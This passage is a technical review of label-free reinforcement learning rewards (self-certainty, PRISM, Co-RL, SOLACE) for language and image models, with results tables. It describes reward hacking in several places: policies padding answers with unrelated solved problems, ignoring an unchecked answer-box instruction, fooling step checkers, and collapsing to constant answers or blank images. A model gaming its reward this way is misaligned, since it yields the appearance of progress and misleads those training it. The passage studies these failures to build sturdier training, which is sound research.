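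The evidence for KL-Cov itself is harder to interpret. On the 1.5B model, coefficients of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 all kept training stable for 280 updates. *Two is better than one* presents this as robustness, but seeing so little effect across a 200-fold range makes it unclear how the penalty works. For a token in a rollout with an advantage of 1, the penalty at the smallest coefficient opposes the update with about 1/2,000 of the reward's strength. The benefit may come partly from removing the clipping on the selected tokens, or from chance differences between runs, since the paper reports only one run per setting. The framework's description in the paper's title has changed from "collapse-free" to "collapse-resistant".

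### When the two rewards stop correcting each other

The agreement reward should discourage templates without an answer, but self-certainty can cancel its effect. Suppose six of seven rollouts use the template and the seventh gives an answer. The seventh has the only readable answer, so its agreement reward is 1, which normalises to 2.45. If the six templates all have the same high self-certainty and the seventh rollout has a lower score, its normalised self-certainty is −2.45. The two normalised rewards then average to zero for every rollout, and the group no longer pushes the model back towards answering. Once all seven use the template, they all get the same agreement reward, so it has no effect.

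This arithmetic could explain why the combination without KL-Cov eventually failed in the same way as self-certainty alone, but the paper does not test this explanation. The same problem arises when every rollout gives the same answer, because only differences in self-certainty then affect the update. Training therefore resembles Intuitor more as the votes become more unanimous.

A fixed answer in a fluent, predictable paragraph would also score highly on both measures. KL-Cov might slow the model in learning to produce one, but its penalty, like clipping, does not limit how far the model moves in total from its starting point. The ordinary KL penalty does limit this, but it did not stop the other runs from collapsing.

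### PRISM adds a model that checks each step

In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that internal rewards failed in long training. They then combined self-certainty with a process reward model, a separate model that scores the individual steps of a solution. PRISM still needs no correct answers for its training problems, but it doesn't rely only on the policy's own confidence.

They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with three internal rewards: token entropy, average log-probability and self-certainty. Each run lasted 300 updates, about six passes through the data. Accuracy rose quickly during the first pass under all three rewards and later fell. Token entropy failed first and self-certainty last. Responses grew longer as accuracy fell.

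The policies trained with entropy and log-probability repeated themselves without solving the problem. The policy trained with self-certainty added unrelated problems. In one example, it correctly found a remainder of 23, then started calculating the eigenvectors of a matrix, then moved on to another matrix problem.

Zhao and colleagues had seen this hack with a frozen scorer, but here the current policy supplied the score. The system prompt also told the model to stop immediately after putting its answer in a box, so that instruction does not reliably prevent the hack. In the remainder example, the model never wrote the box after which it was supposed to stop.

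Ghimire and colleagues also measured the correlation between average reward and true accuracy over successive updates. It was close to zero for all three rewards, and self-certainty stayed high when accuracy collapsed. Someone training a model without correct answers therefore cannot use the reward to tell when to stop.

This finding is about batch averages, so it does not directly measure how well confidence ranks answers to the same question, which is what GRPO uses. Wilson and colleagues found that, at the start of training, the update from self-certainty pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from correct answers. Both results can be true if self-certainty is useful early on and loses its value as the policy learns to exploit it.

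On MATH500, the self-certainty scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, and Intuitor raised both. The process reward model separated correct from incorrect answers better. However, the comparison mixed answers to different problems, as did Zhao and colleagues' similar test.

### How PRISM computes its reward

The process reward model is GenPRM-7B, a language model that writes a critique of a solution before giving a verdict of yes or no on each paragraph. The score for a paragraph is the probability of "yes". GenPRM also judges whether the solution is complete, meaning that it gives an answer, whether or not the answer is right. If $m$ is the lowest paragraph score and $c$ the completeness score, the reward is

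$$r = \frac{2mc}{m+c}.$$

A solution whose weakest paragraph scores 0.4 and whose completeness score is 0.9 gets a reward of 0.55. Using the lowest paragraph score stops the model from gaining reward by adding a solved problem, because good extra paragraphs cannot raise the lowest score. Ghimire and colleagues found the minimum more stable than the average in early tests.

They first used this reward alone for 300 updates. It kept rising while measured accuracy improved and then dropped suddenly. This time response length stayed stable, but the model had stopped putting its answers in a box. The accuracy checker processed only the text inside the box, so part of the drop was a measurement error. Still, the model was not following an instruction that its reward did not check.

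The model had quickly learned to box its answers when trained on self-certainty, so PRISM adds that reward back. Like GDPO, it normalises the two rewards separately, then computes $A = \gamma A_{\text{certainty}} + A_{\text{process}}$. For the 3B model, $\gamma$ fell from 1 to 0 during training, gradually phasing out self-certainty. For the 7B model, $\gamma$ stayed at 1.

The table shows final accuracy in percent. The 3B model trained on MATH and the 7B model on the harder problems in DAPO. Minerva contains quantitative science problems.

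| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | no training | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 |
| | correct answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 |
| | self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| | process reward | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| | PRISM | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no training | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| | correct answers | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |
| | self-certainty | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
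| | process reward | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| | PRISM | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |

Ghimire and colleagues report an average gain of about 34 percentage points over Intuitor. The average gain was 54 points for the 3B model, where Intuitor had collapsed, and 14 points for the 7B model, mainly from GSM8K.

The 7B result is weak evidence about late collapse, because the listed settings give only 73 updates. They also limit PRISM to 1,024 tokens per response during training, compared with 3,072 for Intuitor. A shorter limit leaves less room for padding, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The 3B runs are better evidence, since they lasted 300 updates with the same length limit for both methods.

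A policy could still raise its reward by writing solutions whose mistakes GenPRM misses. GenPRM reads the policy's text as part of its prompt, so persuasive wording might also influence its verdict. Using the minimum paragraph score may encourage the policy to leave out difficult steps, since every extra paragraph is another chance of a low score. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that GenPRM's ability limits what PRISM can achieve and that they cannot guarantee protection against hacking.

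### A step checker trained without labels

Process reward models usually learn from solutions in which people, or programs given the final answers, have marked the mistakes. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without either kind of label.

Their method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and uses the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives these signs. To score a guess about where the first mistake occurs, it adds the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after the suspected step. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after a solution's three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. The method then favours step 2 as the first mistake, with a score of log 0.9 + log 0.7 = −0.46. A mistake at step 1 scores −2.30, and a mistake at step 3 scores −2.00, as does a solution with no mistakes.

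The trainer scores many solutions in one long prompt, so the labels on earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. This created a version of the constant-answer shortcut, because giving every solution the same label could produce a very high score regardless of where the mistakes were. Gadetsky and colleagues corrected the scores for this, then trained the checker on them.

On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the trained checker scored 8 to 13 points higher than the same language model judging each solution separately. The checker may still be less accurate than the best supervised ones.

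They then used it to train three Qwen models on MATH problems of moderate to high difficulty. For comparison, they trained a supervised checker with the same architecture on the same solutions, using human labels for the steps. Both checkers stayed fixed while the policy trained.

Training on the supervised checker collapsed in fewer than 50 updates with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training on the unsupervised checker showed no signs of hacking at any point with either model. It raised the 1.5B model's average accuracy on three benchmarks to 47.3%, compared with 43.2% for training on correct answers. The supervised checker reached 45.8% at its last checkpoint before hacking.

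With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, policies learned to hack both checkers before training ended. The supervised checker failed too quickly for the researchers to evaluate the resulting policy, while the policy trained with the unsupervised one made useful gains before hacking it. Adding a reward for correct answers on 10% of the data did not prevent hacking with this model. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why their checker is more robust, but their results suggest that a scorer's skill at finding mistakes in ordinary solutions is a poor guide to how well it withstands a policy trained to exploit it.

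### From rephrased questions to separate models

Another approach keeps majority voting but takes the votes from responses other than the ones being scored. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this partly by asking a model the same question in two wordings and using the majority answer to one as the label for responses to the other. If a phrase in the original question misleads the model, the rephrased version may still produce the correct majority answer.

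*Co-rewarding* argues that a reward based on a single view can create a "self-consistent illusion", in which the model becomes more consistent without becoming more correct. One version of the method asks the same question in two ways, which helps only when the wording caused the mistake. If the model lacks a concept or applies the wrong formula, it is likely to give the same wrong answer to both wordings. Another version takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model.

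Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, replace the second view with a second model. Two models with separate parameters answer the same question, and each model's majority answer becomes the label for the other. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's majority answer and 0 otherwise. Each model then trains on its own responses with GRPO. Neither model receives the other's reasoning.

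In the TTRL example, five of eight rollouts gave the answer 12 and two gave the correct answer, 15, so training reinforced 12. Suppose those rollouts come from model A. If model B's majority answer is 15, A gets the same update as if the trainer had used the correct answer. If B's majority answer is also 12, the update is the same as under TTRL. If B's majority answer is one that A never gave, all of A's rewards are zero and A learns nothing from the question. So B can correct A's wrong majority answer only when B's majority answer is right and at least some of A's rollouts also reach it.

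### Why the models' errors have to differ

Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a question has one right answer and all wrong answers count as one. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the models' probabilities of answering correctly, and $V(p)$ the probability that a majority vote is correct. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the expected changes during training are

$$\dot p_A = q(p_A)\,[2V(p_B)-1], \qquad \dot p_B = q(p_B)\,[2V(p_A)-1],$$

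where $q$ is positive whenever a model is not completely certain. Whether A improves therefore depends only on whether B's majority is right more often than wrong. If $p_A + p_B = 1$, the two models move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the sum stays at 1. Above this line, both models converge to the right answer, and below it, both converge to the wrong one.

| Starting probabilities | Final probabilities, own votes | Final probabilities, each other's votes |
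|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise cases like the first row, where the stronger model corrects the weaker one. But in the second row, the weaker model leads the stronger one to the wrong answer. If all pairs of starting probabilities were equally likely, the average final accuracy would be 50% with either kind of vote. Peer training does better only when more pairs gain than lose.

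Two models that have the same probability of being right on every question gain nothing, as the last two rows show. The benefit comes from questions where one model is confidently right and the other is wrong. Actual training may work somewhat better than this analysis suggests, because when two models make different mistakes, each model's labels often match none of the other's responses and have no effect.

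### What different models and wordings added

Yang and colleagues made the models' errors differ by updating each model's parameters separately, pairing models from different families and giving one model rephrased questions. The full version, Co-RL+, uses all three methods. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, rephrased the questions, so this version had some outside help.

Each pair consisted of a Qwen2.5 base model and an instruction-tuned Llama model of similar size. In one pair, both models had 3 billion parameters, and in the other they had 7 and 8 billion. All four models trained on the harder problems in MATH. The table shows average accuracy in percent across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

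| Model | No training | Correct answers | TTRL | RENT | Intuitor | Co-rewarding, slow copy | Co-RL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 44.8 | 46.6 | 47.7 |

Co-RL+ raised the averages by 3.0 to 7.9 points. It beat the best other method that doesn't use correct answers by 0.8 to 2.0 points, and it slightly beat training on correct answers for all four models.

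Gains over TTRL were larger when the models agreed less, with a correlation of 0.88 across twelve runs. Under TTRL, a model always agrees with its own label. By the end of training, two separately updated models from the same family gave the same majority answer to 79.8% of questions. This fell to 68.4% for models from different families, and to 60.4% when one of them also received rephrased questions. Average accuracy over the four models rose with each of these changes, from 47.9% with TTRL to 49.8% with Co-RL+.

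This supports the explanation, but disagreement alone does not help, because two models can disagree when both are guessing. A more direct measure, taken before training, is the share of problems that exactly one of the two models solved. It was 29% to 31% for models from different families and 19% to 25% for two copies of the same model, so mixed pairs had more chances to correct each other.

A weaker model can also help a stronger one. When Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B labelled each other's answers, the smaller model improved from 42.1% to 47.8% and the larger from 50.4% to 57.4%. When the 3B model served only as a teacher, the 7B model reached 55.8%. Llama-3.1-8B started out weaker than Qwen2.5-7B too, but it was a better partner than Qwen2.5-3B, raising Qwen2.5-7B to 58.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Llama's errors differing more from those of Qwen2.5-7B, although Llama also started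 out slightly more accurate than the 3B model.

Co-RL also worked for models that answer questions about images. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-VL with InternVL3.5 at two sizes and trained each pair on two datasets. Average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 4.4 points. In one run, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 51.9% to 48.0%, whereas Co-RL raised it to 54.4%. TTRL did slightly better than Co-RL in two of the eight comparisons, both with InternVL.

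In longer training on text, TTRL's labels became less accurate and its performance collapsed, while Co-RL remained stable. By the end of training, Co-RL's accuracy on MATH500 was about 22 points higher than TTRL's for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training two models takes about twice as much compute as training one, so Yang and colleagues also compared each pair with the same two models trained separately using TTRL. Co-RL still did better, whether they tested the models individually or combined their votes.

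### How peer models could still collapse together

Two models that both answer "1" to every question give each other full reward. In the simplified analysis, agreement on a wrong answer is as stable as agreement on the right one. This outcome is harder to reach with separate models, because both have to learn to give the same wrong answer.

The risk is greatest on hard questions, where few responses are correct and a habitual answer can more easily win the vote. If model B's votes are scattered and 1 wins with a small share, training reinforces every response from model A that also ends in 1. A may then give B the same label. Models from different families often learn from similar data, so they may share default guesses as well as misconceptions. If one model collapses to a constant answer first, that answer becomes the other model's label on every question.

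Adding more models does not remove this problem. Yang and colleagues also trained groups of three, in which each model took its labels from the next one in a ring. All five of the models they tested improved, and none did worse than when trained with correct answers, but a shared mistake can pass around a ring as it can between two models. Co-RL also scores only final answers, so its reward would not discourage two models from writing incoherent text before an answer they agree on.

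## Rewarding image models for recovering noise: SOLACE

Language-model rewards depend on token probabilities or on final answers that a program can compare. A rectified-flow image model produces neither, so it needs another measure of confidence. Kim and Cho's method, SOLACE (Self-Originating LAtent Confidence Estimation), uses denoising confidence, which is how accurately the model recovers noise added to its own image.

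The idea comes from 3D generation, where researchers had already used text-to-image models to evaluate 3D shapes. Kim and Cho assume that a model trained on huge numbers of captioned images will recover noise most accurately from images that look real and match their prompts.

### From a finished image to a reward

The main model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), which has 2.5 billion parameters. It generates a latent, a compressed array of numbers that a separate decoder turns into pixels. SOLACE scores the latent directly, so the trainer doesn't have to decode it.

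For each prompt, the trainer generates 16 latents from different starting noise. It then draws four random noise patterns and uses these and their negatives as eight noise probes, which therefore average exactly zero. All 16 latents get the same probes, so differences between their scores do not come from differences in the probes.

The trainer mixes each probe $\epsilon$ into the finished latent $z_0$ at a noise level $t$, using the same formula as in rectified-flow training. The network then predicts the velocity from the mixture $z_t$, the noise level and the prompt $c$. Adding the known latent to this prediction gives an estimate of the noise:

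$$\hat\epsilon = v_\theta(z_t, t, c) + z_0.$$

The mean squared error, $\text{MSE}_t$, is the average squared difference between $\hat\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ over the eight probes. The score at that noise level is

$$S_t = -\log(\text{MSE}_t + \delta),$$

where $\delta = 10^{-6}$ prevents the logarithm of zero. The reward is the average score over several noise levels, five in the main experiments.

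Suppose one element of the latent is 0.6 and its noise is −1.0, so the true velocity is −1.6. If the network predicts −1.4, the estimated noise is −0.8 and the squared error is 0.04. The error in the noise equals the error in the velocity because the trainer adds the true latent value to the predicted velocity. Estimating the noise from the mixture alone would multiply the error by $1-t$. The logarithm would turn this factor into a constant shared by every image at that noise level, so it would hardly affect the advantages.

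Because the score is logarithmic, halving the error also adds about 0.69 to it, whether the error falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Kim and Cho chose this form partly because it reduces the influence of outliers. But it keeps rewarding a model for making easy images easier, until the error approaches $\delta$ and the score nears its maximum of 13.8. Self-certainty has a similar weakness, since it keeps rising after a prediction is almost certain.

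The trainer standardises the scores at each noise level across the batch before averaging over levels, so a level with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Flow-GRPO then computes the advantages. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *CANDOR* that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, whereas the usual formula uses that of the group. A group of images with nearly equal scores therefore gets small advantages.

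SOLACE needs no separate reward model, but scoring an image takes about twice as many network evaluations as generating it. Scoring uses eight probes at each of five noise levels, for a total of 40 evaluations. Generation takes about 20, because the sampler runs for ten steps and evaluates the network with and without the prompt at each step.

### Why a blank image scores well

In early tests, Kim and Cho found that training could easily end in blank or textureless images. A toy calculation, which does not come from their paper, shows how such images can earn a high reward. Suppose every element of a latent is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance $s^2$. A detailed latent has a large variance and a nearly blank one a small variance. If the scorer has learned this distribution, its lowest possible error is

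$$\text{MSE} = \frac{s^2}{(1-t)^2 s^2 + t^2}.$$

The scorer has to estimate how much of the mixture comes from the latent and how much from the noise. If the latent is always close to zero, the mixture is almost exactly $t\,\epsilon$, and dividing by $t$ recovers the noise.

The table shows the errors and rewards at $t = 0.5$, ignoring $\delta$. It also includes a frozen scorer whose predictions are still based on a variance of 1. At this noise level, the frozen scorer's best prediction of the velocity is always zero, so its error is $1 + s^2$.

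| Variance of the latent | Error, adapted scorer | Reward, adapted scorer | Error, frozen scorer | Reward, frozen scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.69 | 2 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.01 | 1.1 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.23 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

Cutting the variance to a hundredth of its original value raises the reward by 3.9 if the scorer adapts, but only by 0.7 if it stays fixed. With online scoring, a network that learns to make nearly blank latents also gets better at recovering the noise added to them, which raises their scores further.

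A blank image can score well even if the scorer isn't given its colour in advance. Suppose 1,000 elements of a latent share one unknown value, again with a variance of 1. The scorer can estimate this value by averaging the mixture over those elements, which reduces the error at $t=0.5$ from 2 to about 0.004. A plain wall or a smooth sky could therefore raise the reward of an otherwise detailed picture.

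Real latents are more complicated than this. A pretrained network has been trained on flat images and can often detect one through the noise, so a real frozen scorer would probably reward blankness more than the table suggests. The network also receives the prompt. Kim and Cho say this reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk of reinforcing images that are common regardless of the prompt. In the toy calculation, the prompt has no effect because the scorer already uses the latents' distribution.

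### The overconfidence spike

Kim and Cho studied collapse by tracking the average denoising confidence of each batch during training. In the runs that failed, confidence rose steeply and stayed high, and the model then produced images with little texture. They call this rise an "overconfidence spike". In the run with their standard settings, confidence increased steadily.

A trainer can watch for this spike without labels or human ratings. The majority-vote reward gave a similar warning in language models, but self-certainty did not. However, images could also become plainer gradually, without a spike.

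Training on more than 60% of the denoising steps triggered the spike, as did generating the rollouts without classifier-free guidance (CFG). Kim and Cho found that a KL penalty alone did not prevent these failures.

Their KL penalty compares the average next latent predicted by the policy, $\mu_\theta$, with the one predicted by the reference model, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2},$$

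where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the randomness that Flow-GRPO adds at that step. The penalty had a weight of 0.04 in the main experiments. A much larger weight might have stopped the collapse, but it would also have opposed useful changes.

### Training only on the later steps

The sampler takes ten denoising steps during training and 40 when making images for evaluation. According to Lee and colleagues, the trainer leaves out the last of the ten steps and applies the GRPO loss to the six before it, so the update directly changes the probabilities of what the sampler did in those six steps.

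To score the completed latent, the trainer adds noise to it again at the levels of the last five of those nine steps and measures the errors. In Kim and Cho's settings, these levels do not depend on how many steps the trainer updates, so a run that trains on more steps can use the same scoring rule and still collapse.

SOLACE says that training on too many denoising steps exposes early ones that are easy to exploit. This makes sense because the latent is still mostly noise in those steps and the layout isn't fixed yet. A policy that learns to change them could steer the whole image towards a blank one, while changes to later steps affect an image that already has some structure.

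The protection is only partial because the network uses the same weights at every step, so an update computed from later steps also changes its predictions at earlier ones. The safe number of steps may also vary between models. For FLUX.1-Dev, a 12-billion-parameter image model, Kim and Cho trained on the last 50% of the steps because this was more stable.

They argue that denoising confidence is easier to protect from reward hacking than an external reward model, because the trainer knows what the bad solution looks like and can change the reward to exclude it. One of their examples is training only on later denoising steps, but this doesn't change the reward, so a blank image still scores just as well. It only makes blank images harder for the policy to reach, and if the policy found another way to produce plain images, it would still earn a high reward.

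### Guidance in sampling but not in scoring

SOLACE generates its training images using classifier-free guidance (CFG) with a scale of 4.5, but scores them without it. The score is therefore based on the model's unguided prediction for the prompt.

Kim and Cho suggest that sampling without CFG leads to collapse because it reduces exploration and inflates apparent confidence. But their own measurements show lower confidence without guidance. They generated images from the same model with three sampling settings and scored them all in the same way:

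| Sampling setting | Average denoising confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 steps, no CFG | 0.31 |
| 10 steps, CFG | 0.52 |
| 20 steps, CFG | 0.98 |

The inflation must therefore develop during training. One possible explanation is that guidance pushes the images towards what the prompt describes, so blank images stay rare in each group and training has few of them to reinforce.

Kim and Cho's main reason for rewarding confidence is that, in the same measurements, both image quality and confidence rise from the first setting to the third. However, GRPO compares images generated with the same settings for the same prompt, and the measurements do not show that the more confident images in such a group are better. Ten-step sampling may also leave small errors in the latent that make it harder to denoise, whatever the image depicts.

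Using CFG in the scoring as well gave worse results, especially for text in images. The paper suggests this may be because a model could then raise its reward by exploiting the guidance instead of improving its ordinary predictions.

### Results on SD3.5-M

The main run lasted 2,000 iterations and took about 30 hours on eight GPUs. It trained only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the network. The prompts came from a collection for training models to write text in images. They typically described a scene and specified the exact words to appear on a sign or screen.

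Kim and Cho tested the model with several automatic measures. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. For the OCR test, a program reads the text in each image, and the score is 1 minus the share of characters that would need correcting, with a minimum of zero. If an image should show "Steep Drop" and two of its nine letters are wrong, it scores 0.78. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt according to CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are models that predict human preferences.

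| Model | GenEval | OCR | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.282 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.84 |
| SD3.5-M with SOLACE | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.288 | 22.41 | 0.278 | 0.87 |
| SD3.5-L | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.289 | 22.91 | 0.288 | 0.96 |

SOLACE raised the model's GenEval and OCR scores by 0.06 each, bringing it close to SD3.5-L, which has more than three times as many parameters. The OCR test used the same kind of prompts as training, so the GenEval gain is better evidence of general improvement. However, Lee and colleagues found almost no gain on either test when they re-evaluated the public SOLACE model.

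The preference scores barely changed. PickScore rose by 0.07, compared with a gap of 0.57 between SD3.5-M and SD3.5-L. HPSv2.1 fell from 0.279 to 0.278 in the main results, although the paper describes gains on every measure. A table in the Kim and Cho supplement gives 0.284 for what appears to be the same model and test, so the direction of this change is uncertain.

People in a user study were more positive about SOLACE. Kim and Cho collected about 3,600 responses from 40 participants, who compared pairs of images from SD3.5-M with and without SOLACE. For each pair, participants chose the more realistic and appealing image, then the one that matched the prompt better, and could answer "same" to either question. They favoured SOLACE on both questions, with prompts from two different collections.

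This is hard to reconcile with the almost flat preference scores. Both findings could be correct, because the study used different prompts from the automatic tests and models that predict human preferences make mistakes. Kim and Cho nevertheless list weak alignment with human preference as a limitation of their reward.

To check whether SOLACE made the images less varied, Kim and Cho generated 64 images for each of 50 prompts and measured the average distance between their CLIP representations. It was 0.9519 before training and 0.9545 afterwards. This is evidence against a collapse to one image per prompt, but it does not rule out a general loss of detail, since images can all become plainer while still showing different objects or layouts.

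SOLACE hardly changed CLIPScore on prompts that combine concepts in unusual ways, moving it from 0.2752 to 0.2746. It therefore did no measurable harm on these prompts, but the improvement in CLIPScore on ordinary prompts did not carry over to them.

### How the other settings affected the gains

The next table compares the standard recipe with versions that each change one setting. The standard recipe uses online scoring, 16 rollouts per prompt and text-rendering prompts.

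| Version | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.65 | 0.61 | 22.34 | 0.84 |
| standard recipe | 0.71 | 0.67 | 22.41 | 0.87 |
| CFG in scoring | 0.68 | 0.59 | 22.39 | 0.85 |
| offline scoring | 0.69 | 0.61 | 22.36 | 0.82 |
| 8 rollouts per prompt | 0.70 | 0.64 | 22.28 | 0.75 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 0.61 | 0.51 | 21.73 | 0.16 |
| no negative advantages | 0.69 | 0.62 | 21.57 | 0.91 |
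| separate reward for each step | 0.67 | 0.60 | 22.36 | 0.83 |
| GenEval prompts | 0.71 | 0.62 | 22.35 | 0.80 |
| PickScore prompts | 0.70 | 0.62 | 22.13 | 0.65 |

**Online and offline scoring.** Offline scoring, which uses a frozen scorer, improved the GenEval score but left the OCR score at its starting value. Kim and Cho did not see the severe reward hacking that occurred with offline scoring in the Intuitor experiments. They suggest that online scoring works better because the model's confidence becomes more reliable as the model improves.

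The difference may be partly because a latent has a fixed size, so an image model cannot lengthen its output with easy material, although it can replace a detailed background with a plain one. A frozen scorer may also give the policy less to gain from blank images, as it does in the toy calculation. If so, offline scoring would be safer for images, even if online scoring gives better results before any collapse.

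**Group size.** Training with 32 rollouts per prompt left the model worse than before on all four measures in the table. Each sampling batch held 64 images, so it covered four prompts with groups of 16 but only two with groups of 32. Kim and Cho attribute the instability to the smaller variety of prompts. The largest groups may also have contained more extreme images, since the plainest of 32 images is likely to be plainer than the plainest of 16.

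With groups of eight, the batch covered more prompts, but OCR and ImageReward scores were lower than with groups of 16. The number of prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt changed together, so the comparison cannot show which matters more.

When Kim and Cho set every negative advantage to zero, so that training no longer made low-scoring images less likely, GenEval and OCR improved less. The preference models gave conflicting results on appearance, with ImageReward rising to 0.91 and PickScore falling to 21.57, well below its starting value. A separate score for visual appeal was 5.80, compared with 5.39 under the standard recipe.

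**Rewards for each step.** SOLACE normally gives every trained step the same reward, based on the average over the probed noise levels. Calculating a separate reward for each step did worse on GenEval and brought the OCR score slightly below its starting value. The paper's explanation is that a better score at one noise level does not necessarily mean a better final image.

Training on any of the three prompt collections gave a GenEval score of 0.70 or 0.71, but only the text-rendering prompts produced a large OCR gain. Kim and Cho conclude that confidence is most reliable when prompts are detailed and explicit. The gain could also be explained by the text-rendering prompts' similarity to the OCR test, because the other collections give the model little practice in writing text.

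The PickScore prompts, which are more open-ended, lowered both preference scores. One of them specifies only a woman petting a cat. This leaves the background and style open, which may give the policy more freedom to make an image easier to denoise without omitting anything the prompt requires. The GenEval prompts are also short, but they specify objects, numbers or positions.

**Noise probes.** The number of probes made little difference in the published results. With four, eight and 16 probes, GenEval scores were 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70, and OCR scores were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.67. Kim and Cho give lower GenEval scores on an earlier project page, 0.66 for four probes and 0.67 for 16.

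The two scores reported for four probes differ by almost as much as the whole gain from SOLACE. A correction or a repeated evaluation could explain the discrepancy, but it still makes small differences elsewhere in the ablations hard to trust, such as the 0.02 between online and offline scoring on GenEval. The failure with 32 rollouts is large enough to be more convincing.

### Mixed results on other models

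Kim and Cho also applied SOLACE to three other image models. SD3.5-L is the larger version of their main model. FLUX.1-Dev also uses rectified flow but has a different design, and SDXL is an older diffusion model. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-L | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 21.86 → 21.91 | 0.264 → 0.253 | 0.70 → 0.65 |
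| FLUX.1-Dev | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 22.84 → 22.69 | 0.274 → 0.292 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| SDXL | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.127 → 0.144 | 22.34 → 22.33 | 0.274 → 0.270 | 0.67 → 0.70 |

Text rendering improved in all three models. GenEval scores improved in two but stayed the same for FLUX, although the paper reports consistent gains in composition. Some preference scores rose and others fell.

The low starting scores make the GenEval gains difficult to interpret. Kim and Cho measured 0.51 for the original SD3.5-L, compared with the published value of 0.71 they also list. After SOLACE training, the model scored 0.58, still below the published value. For SDXL, they report 0.23 in this experiment but 0.55 in their main results. If the evaluation settings lowered these scores, SOLACE may have recovered some of the lost performance rather than added a new ability.

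A drawback appeared at higher image resolution. Kim and Cho trained the main model on 512 × 512 pixel images. When they used it to make 1024 × 1024 images, SOLACE raised GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and OCR from 0.57 to 0.64, but ImageReward fell from 1.15 to 1.00 and HPSv2.1 from 0.305 to 0.283.

Training at the higher resolution did not prevent this. GenEval reached 0.68 and OCR 0.63, but ImageReward fell to 0.93 and the visual-appeal score fell from 5.98 to 5.38. PickScore rose from 21.91 to 22.48. The images followed instructions better by some measures but became less attractive by others. The results at 512 × 512 mostly don't show this change.

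SOLACE also trains Wan2.1-1.3B, a model that generates short videos. Scores for the consistency of the subject and background each rose by 0.01, while the visual-quality score fell by 0.01. The score for movement rose from 0.47 to 0.51, so the videos did not become more consistent by containing less movement.

### Whether SOLACE relieves the hacking of external rewards

The final claim concerns models already trained on an external reward. Kim and Cho took three versions of SD3.5-M that other researchers had trained with Flow-GRPO, one on GenEval, one on OCR and one on PickScore, and continued training them with SOLACE. The table shows the scores before and after this second stage.

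| External reward in the first stage | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 22.51 → 22.50 | 0.272 → 0.277 | 1.06 → 1.06 |
| OCR | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 22.41 → 22.45 | 0.280 → 0.284 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| PickScore | 0.54 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 23.50 → 22.73 | 0.314 → 0.286 | 1.26 → 1.07 |

The PickScore case gives the strongest support for the claim. Training on PickScore had made images more appealing but lowered SD3.5-M's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.54. For example, a prompt for a yellow bicycle and a red motorcycle produced a yellow motorcycle, and a prompt for red skis and a brown tie added an unwanted person. After SOLACE training, the model followed both prompts, and its GenEval score rose to 0.77.

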